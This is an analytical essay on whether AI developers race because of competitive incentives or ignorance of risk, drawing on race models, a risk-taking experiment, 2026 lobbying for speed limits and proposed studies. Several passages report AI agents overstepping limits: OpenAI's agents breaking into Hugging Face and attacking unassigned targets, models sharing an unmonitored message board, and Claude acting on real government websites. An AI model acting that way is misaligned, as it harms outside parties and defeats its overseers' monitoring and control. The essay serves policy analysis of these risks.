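The race models mostly suggest that having fewer developers is better. In Gan's model, adding companies raises the risk of catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can make society better off in some circumstances. So can the entry of a cautious public developer, which increases the number of developers but is not eager to race.

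Gans gives a reason to keep developing many approaches to AI. Military needs shaped early choices of nuclear reactor, and the industry then stuck with those designs even though others might have been safer or more efficient. Something similar could happen with AI, and if the dominant design proved harmful after everyone had adopted it, regulators would have no better design to switch to. Gans argues that markets tend to explore too few designs because companies and scientists gain more from improving the leading one.

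Suppose each developer's system has a 30% chance of being harmful, and their faults are independent.

| Developers | Chance that at least one system is safe | Chance that at least one system is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 91% | 51% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 83% |

If people can easily withdraw harmful systems, the middle column matters more, because they need only one good system. If a single failure would be permanent, the last column matters more, and each new developer adds to the danger. So the disagreement about the number of developers also depends largely on whether failures can be reversed. If all the developers' systems shared the same faults, the chances would stay at 70% and 30% however many developers there were, and adding developers would increase racing without adding variety.

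Variety among AI systems can also weaken a race. Choi and colleagues find that with accurate tests, companies are more likely to release too early when their systems share faults. A company whose system is safe then knows its rival's probably is too, so it expects to need a head start. Companies also learn more from two early releases than from one, unless the systems have identical faults or the tests already find every fault.

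More developers bring more judgements of the risk, but the most optimistic one can still act alone unless they have agreed to vote or share estimates. This is the unilateralist's curse, and competition can make it worse by giving developers who judge the risk correctly a reason to follow. In the middle column of the table of release choices, suppose the risk were 60% instead of 57%. Each company would earn 0.2 if both waited and 0.16 if it alone released early, so two well-informed companies could both wait. But if one underestimated the risk and released early, the other would earn 0.1 by following and only 0.04 by waiting, so one company's mistake could lead both to release early.

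Outside reviewers can judge a system without being able to release one, so a government can get another opinion without licensing another developer. It can also encourage variety without adding companies at the frontier. Gans suggests public funding for neglected designs, and Choi and colleagues want academic researchers to have more computing power and data. Choi and colleagues also recommend public support for models that anyone can download, to reduce the advantage of being first. That suits ordinary products better than dangerous ones, since their analysis assumes that companies can withdraw an unsafe system, and they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

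Merging the leading companies would reduce the pressure to race but make more depend on one group's judgement. If banks, hospitals and government agencies all relied on the merged company's model, a single fault could disrupt them all at once. Consolidation is therefore safest when outsiders can inspect the company and customers have an alternative to its model.

### Policies that both diagnoses support

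A small trial that a regulator can end is useful under either diagnosis. It produces evidence for people who don't know the risk, and it limits the damage a developer with bad incentives can do before anyone knows the results. The two-stage sandbox rule that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend works this way. The trial should be large enough to reveal the likely harms. The regulator should decide in advance which results would lead it to end the trial, because a developer earning money from the system will have a reason to dispute bad results.

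Better tests before release also help in both cases. Honest developers can learn from them at little risk to the public, and other developers have less excuse to claim that they can learn only from a full release.

Governments can also prepare for harm. Gans's examples include stronger cybersecurity, support for people who lose their jobs, and a time-stamped digital archive that would expose AI-made forgeries of historical documents. In the two-period example, halving the damage from 4 to 2 would raise the value of a permanent release from −0.4 to 0.8. Such defences work whether the developer was careless or mistaken. They also make the power to withdraw a harmful system less important, and in the example halving the damage would reduce the value of that power from 0.9 to 0.3.

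OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says frontier laboratories should share safety research, what they learn about new risks, and ways to reduce racing. Rivals can learn from safety research without it helping them much to get ahead, and it makes precautions cheaper for companies that would otherwise refuse to pay for them. The companies may respond by developing faster, as they did in Gan's model when safety research became more productive, but there the faster development offset only about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

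## What evidence would tell the two diagnoses apart, and what does it show?

Governments can back small trials, better tests and stronger defences without deciding which diagnosis is right, but most other policies depend on the answer. To tell the two apart, researchers can look at what AI companies lobby for, how people race when they know the odds, and what companies give up after bad news. They can also compare the beliefs of people inside and outside the industry, and read what executives wrote in private.

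### Do companies ask for limits on everyone?

In May 2025 Barnett proposed a test of his own view. If AI companies were trapped in a race that none of them wanted, they would lobby for measures to slow everyone down, while going as fast as they could until those measures took effect. He knew of no such lobbying, and took this as a sign that the companies did not collectively want to go much slower.

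He was broadly right about the companies at that time. Anthropic had taken part in the debates over two California safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, but neither bill limited the speed of AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

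That changed in the summer of 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signatories. Clark later put the total at about 1,337. The signatories all worked for AI companies, though Fudenberg and Koh describe them as computer scientists.

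Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* reports that the signatories described every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". This is how a trapped competitor would describe its position. But the signatories asked for less than Barnett's test requires. According to The Decoder, they wanted the ability to brake if necessary and did not call for a pause.

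Amodei went further in an essay on September 12. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Hassabis added that the details still needed work.

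On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the general pace. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring the gap by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

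Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on that measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

The lobbying that Barnett looked for now exists, though the companies doing it are still developing AI quickly. The lobbying counts against his claim that they collectively prefer something close to the current pace. It doesn't settle why they race, because at least four explanations fit what they have said.

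### Why would a company ask to slow down?

A company trapped by competition would ask for limits on everyone because its own restraint achieves little. In Gan's model, one company's extreme restraint brought only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. But companies were under competitive pressure in 2025 too, so pressure alone can't explain why they began asking for such limits in 2026.

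A change of beliefs explains the timing better. Amodei says two developments convinced him. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

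The two explanations work together in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the earlier example, companies that put the hazard at 2% a year would prefer that everyone race. If they came to believe it was 5%, they would prefer that everyone slow down, but each would still race if it expected its rival to. They would then start asking for a common limit, even though their incentives hadn't changed. On this account, companies were silent in 2025 because of what they believed about the danger, and have kept racing since because of their incentives.

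The silence counts as ignorance only if the companies misjudged the danger. If AI really became more dangerous in 2026, they may have judged the danger correctly in both years. But people who had warned about it for years would say it was foreseeable, in which case the companies were wrong at first and learned later.

Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's speed would help the leader stay in front. OpenAI, Google and Musk's company also supported Amodei, but they would have less reason to want such a limit unless they cared more about keeping out newcomers than about catching up with Anthropic.

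The statements may also be insincere. Berkowitz notes that Amodei's essay appeared 51 days before the midterm elections, when legislators were looking for ways to restrain AI. Berkowitz adds that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

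Sacks's challenge is a poor test of whether companies are trapped, because a trapped company would refuse it. The table shows which actions would be more informative.

| Act | Trapped competitor | Company newly convinced of the danger | Incumbent seeking protection | Cheap talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a statement that creates no duties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backs a binding law with serious penalties | Yes | Yes | Yes, if rivals would find it harder to comply | No |
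| Backs a limit that binds the leaders and exempts small companies | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Slows down alone at a real cost | No, or only briefly | Yes, if it thinks the danger is great enough | No | No |

Suppose 90% of sincere companies would sign a statement and so would 80% of insincere ones. An observer who began with even odds should be only 53% sure that a signatory is sincere. If 70% of sincere companies would back a law with heavy penalties and only 10% of insincere ones would, the observer should be 88% sure that a company backing the law is sincere. Signing the White House Accord is the same kind of evidence as signing a statement, because the accord has no penalties.

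Even supporting a binding law costs a company little if the law has almost no chance of passing. If a law would reduce a company's profit by 100, and the company's support made it a tenth of a percentage point more likely to pass, that support would cost the company 0.1 on average. American legislation had largely stalled when Amodei set out his five elements, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this might change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic. How the companies respond to a bill that could pass will be much better evidence than their statements so far.

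Anthropic's record on the details is mixed. A draft of federal legislation leaked from the company, and critics took it as a sign that Anthropic was retreating from strict rules. Amodei answered them in a post on December 7. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he admitted the company should not have made the draft look like a complete bill, and that its clause overriding state laws was too broad. He promised to support all five elements, and said federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

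An incumbent that hoped to replace strict state laws with a mild federal one would want a broad override. A company could also want one to avoid complying with many different laws. A federal minimum that states can exceed offers an incumbent less protection, so if Anthropic kept Amodei's promise while Congress was writing a bill, that would be some evidence that it wasn't seeking such protection.

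The dispute over perplexity is also hard to interpret, because engineers who sincerely wanted a limit would disagree about how to measure progress, and so would rivals who each preferred the measure that restrained them least. Anthropic's decision to publish its own figures is more informative, since competitors can use them to judge its progress.

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise those projects would pull ahead. A company would need this condition if it feared China as well as its American rivals, but not if those rivals were all that kept it from slowing down. The condition also suits a company that wants an excuse to end the slowdown later, so it would help if Amodei said in advance how he would measure the lead.

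### Do people race when they know the odds?

If ignorance causes the racing, people who know the odds should stop when the odds are bad, but if incentives cause it, they should carry on. Fernández Domingos and Han told their participants the maximum risk of a setback, so their experiment bears on these predictions more directly than the models do.

The analysis covered the choices of 338 people. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. In each round, both participants earned 1 unit if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that participant earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever had gone furthest at the end won 100 units, or 50 in a tie. A setback wiped out everything a participant had earned in the race, and a participant who had played unsafe in half of the rounds faced half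 of the maximum risk of one.

Two people who always play safe therefore expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 units each. Two who always play unsafe would expect 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 units each if neither had a setback, but the risk of a setback lowers that figure. The table gives the expected earnings and what participants did.

| Maximum risk | Each, if both always play safe | Each, if both always play unsafe | If only one always plays unsafe | Share of unsafe choices |
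|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4; the safe player gets 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6; the safe player gets 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2; the safe player gets 5.4 | 56% |

At 10%, racing was the sensible choice because both players earned more if both raced. At 60% and 90%, both lost heavily by racing, but players still chose the unsafe option more than half the time.

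Besides comparing the 60% and 90% groups, the researchers had planned to test whether people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, predicted unsafe play, and they found that it did not. They added the 10% group later, and it differed only slightly from the other two.

The payoffs may explain why raising the risk from 60% to 90% made no difference. If people could only choose between always playing safe and always playing unsafe, both groups faced an assurance game. Someone who expected the other player to play unsafe could do the same at either level of risk without misjudging the danger.

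Participants could also change their play during the race, which makes the 90% group harder to explain. Someone who played safe once and then copied a rival who always raced would stay half a step behind. They would expect about 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 units, more than twice the 6.8 they would get by racing level with the rival. They would also escape the risk, because only the winner or tied winners face it. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) stress this rule in their account of the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

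The experiment shows that people may take large risks even when they know the odds and would bear the whole loss themselves. A law that made AI companies pay for all the harm they cause might therefore do less than the simple rule predicts if it left the prize for winning in place. But the experiment can't show how people behave when one racer endangers everyone, including the company in second place, as an AI catastrophe would.

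However, participants who knew the odds may not have known how much racing would reduce their earnings. They had to pass a test on the rules, but nobody told them that mutual racing at 90% would earn them 6.8 units instead of 59. Pham and colleagues had language models play the game and found that a model could recall the rules well and still be poor at calculating expected payoffs. The same may be true of people. The stakes were also small, with 59 units worth £1.18.

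The exploratory finding that participants were more likely to play unsafe after a rival did so is uncertain. Among participants who had just played safe and were level with their rival, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. But a pair of people who were both inclined to play unsafe could produce this pattern without copying each other. When the researchers accounted for each pair's general level of unsafe play, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, a difference that could have been due to chance.

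The link between falling behind and unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It appeared after rounds in which both players had played safe, and was statistically significant only in the analysis that accounted for each participant's first move. After playing unsafe against a safe rival, participants were slightly more likely to play unsafe again if they were ahead.

The experiment shows that knowledge did not stop the racing. But no group played without competitors, so we can't tell how much, if any, of the unsafe play came from competition rather than from boredom, confusion or a liking for speed.

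### What do companies give up after bad news?

Companies sometimes learn something alarming about their own systems, and how much they then give up helps tell the two diagnoses apart. In the original example, the developer bore 10% of a possible harm of 1,000. If it learns that the risk is 1% instead of 0.1%, its own expected loss rises from 0.1 to 1, so it would give up at most 0.9 more to remove the danger. Total expected harm rises by 9, so a developer that bore all of it would give up as much as 9 more, and would forgo a release worth 5.

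We can therefore roughly estimate the share of the harm that a self-interested company bears itself by dividing the most it gives up after a finding by the increase in harm it expects. If the company believes very bad news but takes only cheap precautions, that suggests it bears little of the harm. An expensive change suggests that ignorance had been the main obstacle. These inferences require competition to stay the same, because a company will also give up more if its rivals slow down.

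Anthropic gave up little in its October 2026 response to unintended actions by Claude. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, the company reported that Claude had taken these actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension may make some tests less realistic, and staff have to rebuild them, but it takes no product off the market. A company could have responded this way whether its problem was bad incentives or ignorance.

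OpenAI gave up more in July. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Companies are competing on speed, so pausing training puts them at a real disadvantage.

OpenAI also learned that it had not been watching its models. The blogger thezvi says in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board, and that it noticed only after the break-in. Once OpenAI had seen the evidence, no outsider had to persuade it of anything. But the delay fits the earlier example of a developer skipping a test because it costs more than it is worth to the company, so bad incentives may have caused this ignorance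 too.

The pause is still hard to interpret. OpenAI may have needed to stop training to find out what had happened, and it faced possible lawsuits and intense public attention. Its rivals were worried too, so competition may have eased for a while.

Governments also made some decisions for the companies that summer. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar. These were among the costliest delays of the year, but they show how companies respond to orders, so counting them as responses to evidence would make the companies look more cautious than they were.

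Safety pledges could be a cleaner test, because a company states in advance what it will do if it finds a danger. In a letter that thezvi reproduces, Senator Sanders reminded three companies of such pledges. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause or delay its models if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Meta and OpenAI had each promised in 2025 to stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk without adequate safeguards. Sanders argued that AI had reached that level and that the companies should stop.

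OpenAI applied its critical threshold to its Astra model. It locked the model down and took extra precautions, but thezvi reports that the company was not interested in a long pause and that Altman still intended to release Astra soon. That could mean the precautions were adequate, or that OpenAI was unwilling to do more. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI both made the pledge and decides whether it has met the conditions.

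In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI could therefore weaken its precautions because of a competitor's release, without new evidence that its own system was safe. This policy applies Shulman's increment, since a company that thinks the world is already in danger counts only the risk it would add. The clause is evidence that OpenAI expected competition to matter, though writing such a clause is weaker evidence than using it.

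The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving, whom thezvi quotes, thinks that information alone should by now be enough to make the leading companies stop capabilities research. He argued after the break-in that doing this research at a leading company was no longer rational for anyone, and that the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma, because if one company stopped, others could follow more easily. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, he puts the hazard in the highest region, where a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. The companies have carried on, which suggests that they see less danger than Irving does or expect to lose more by stopping.

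### Do insiders see less danger than outsiders?

If the prospect of profit distorts developers' beliefs, people who work for AI companies should see less danger than outsiders who have the same evidence. If incentives alone are to blame, both groups should give similar estimates of the danger, and the insiders should go ahead with development anyway.

In *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, about 60% of AI experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with about 40% of those at private companies. Motivated reasoning would produce such a gap, but company staff may also know about precautions that outsiders can't see, and people who distrust companies are less likely to work for one.

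Forecasts of AI progress are less divided. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published its first results in November 2025, found no systematic differences between the forecasts of industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. These forecasts were mostly about how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it, so people who agree on them can still disagree about how dangerous AI would be.

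*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found some support for the ignorance diagnosis in a survey of 111 AI experts. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may have made the other experts worry more, but people who already worry have more reason to read the arguments.

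The estimates of AI risk that insiders volunteer are often higher than those of outsiders. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and signed the July letter, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, although he said his numbers changed from day to day. Amodei has published a lower range of 10% to 25% for a catastrophe. In the surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher put it at 5% to 10%, and the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100.

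These figures are evidence against the idea that everyone in the industry plays down the danger. They are weak evidence of what the average employee believes, because Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, and the most worried have the most reason to publish a number. The questions and dates also differ.

Resignations can bias the comparison in the other direction. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Suppose 20 of 100 employees put the risk at 40% and the rest put it at 5%, so the average is 12%. If half of the worried employees resign, the average among those who stay falls to about 9%, even though nobody has changed their mind or reasoned badly.

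A person's rank may matter more than their employer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He also said that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns. If the people who understand the models best say this while their companies keep scaling, the scientists probably don't lack knowledge, though the executives and investors who decide how fast to go still could.

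### What did executives write in private?

Public statements are poor evidence of what executives believe because executives choose them for an audience, but lawsuits can force companies to hand over emails, minutes and test records. The incentive diagnosis would be supported by a memo showing that managers accepted a high risk estimate and released the system because a rival was close, and the ignorance diagnosis by a memo showing that they rejected the estimate. A record of managers refusing to pay for a test would support both, because it would show incentives producing ignorance.

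Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made some early emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". In 2017 Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create a dictatorship with AGI.

The emails support Shulman's claim that fear of Google's leadership helped lead to OpenAI's founding. They are also consistent with Altman's public warning about superhuman AI in 2015. He saw a grave danger but wanted to build the technology because he expected others to build it anyway. Better information about the danger would not have removed that reason.

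But Altman was writing to a rich potential backer who already feared Google, so he had a motive to stress that fear. The parties to a lawsuit also choose which documents to put before the court. And the emails concern the decision to found a laboratory, before there was a product to sell, so they are weak evidence of how the company decides on releases today.

Other cases concern model releases. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, have sued OpenAI, which denies liability. They allege that the company squeezed months of safety testing for its model GPT-4o into one week to launch it before Google announced a new model. This allegation is not evidence, but it is unusually easy to check. If OpenAI shortened the planned testing period just after managers learned Google's date, without new evidence that the model was safe, competition would be the most likely cause.

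OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. They may have thought the warnings were wrong, or thought they were right but too expensive to act on. Here too, we would need a record of their reasons to know which.

### A study that would separate the diagnoses

Each of these tests leaves either knowledge or competition uncontrolled, so a better study would vary both. Researchers could give people who make or advise on release decisions a file about an imaginary AI system and ask whether they would release it now or delay it for six months. Half would read that the nearest rival was a month behind, and the other half that it was two years behind. Within each half, some would get the test results a company normally has, and others would also get a full investigation showing that the danger was greater.

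The table shows invented results that would support each conclusion, as the share of people who would release at once.

| Nearest rival | Evidence | If competition is the problem | If ignorance is the problem | If both are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month behind | Ordinary | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A month behind | Full | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| Two years behind | Ordinary | 20% | 80% | 75% |
| Two years behind | Full | 20% | 20% | 15% |

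The last column shows why the study needs all four groups. Better evidence and a distant rival each lower the share by 5 points alone, but together they lower it by 65. Someone who tested one change at a time would conclude that neither mattered. A government can make the same mistake when it tries a single remedy on a developer with both problems. A second version of the study could replace the distant rival with a law that made the company pay for all the harm. This would test the effect of the company bearing only part of the harm separately from the effect of the race.

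Participants should also estimate the risk, half of them before reading about the rival and half afterwards. Comparing the two groups' estimates would show whether competition changes what people believe. This would test Sharpe's suggestion that the rewards of AI discourage developers from thinking hard about its dangers. Outsiders with similar training could read the same files, which would solve the problem of unequal information in the surveys.

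With about 80 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, so the basic version needs about 320 people in its four groups. Few people decide on releases at the leading companies, so most participants would have to be engineers, safety researchers and former employees. Participants also lose nothing by delaying an imaginary release, so they might choose the cautious answer because it sounds responsible. That would lower the share choosing to release in every group and could hide the effect of a rival.

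Records of real decisions would show what companies do when delay is expensive. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators who have employee-like access, and they could confidentially record, for each alarming finding, the company's risk estimate, what it knew about its rivals' plans, what it decided, and what the decision cost. Companies don't fully control when findings turn up, and some come when a rival is about to release a model while others come when none is. If companies' risk estimates are equally high in both situations but they delay only when no rival is close to a release, incentives are the more likely cause. If they delay whenever their estimate is high, but it rarely is, ignorance is more likely. The evaluators would have to record the estimate before the company made its decision, since managers could otherwise choose an estimate to justify it.
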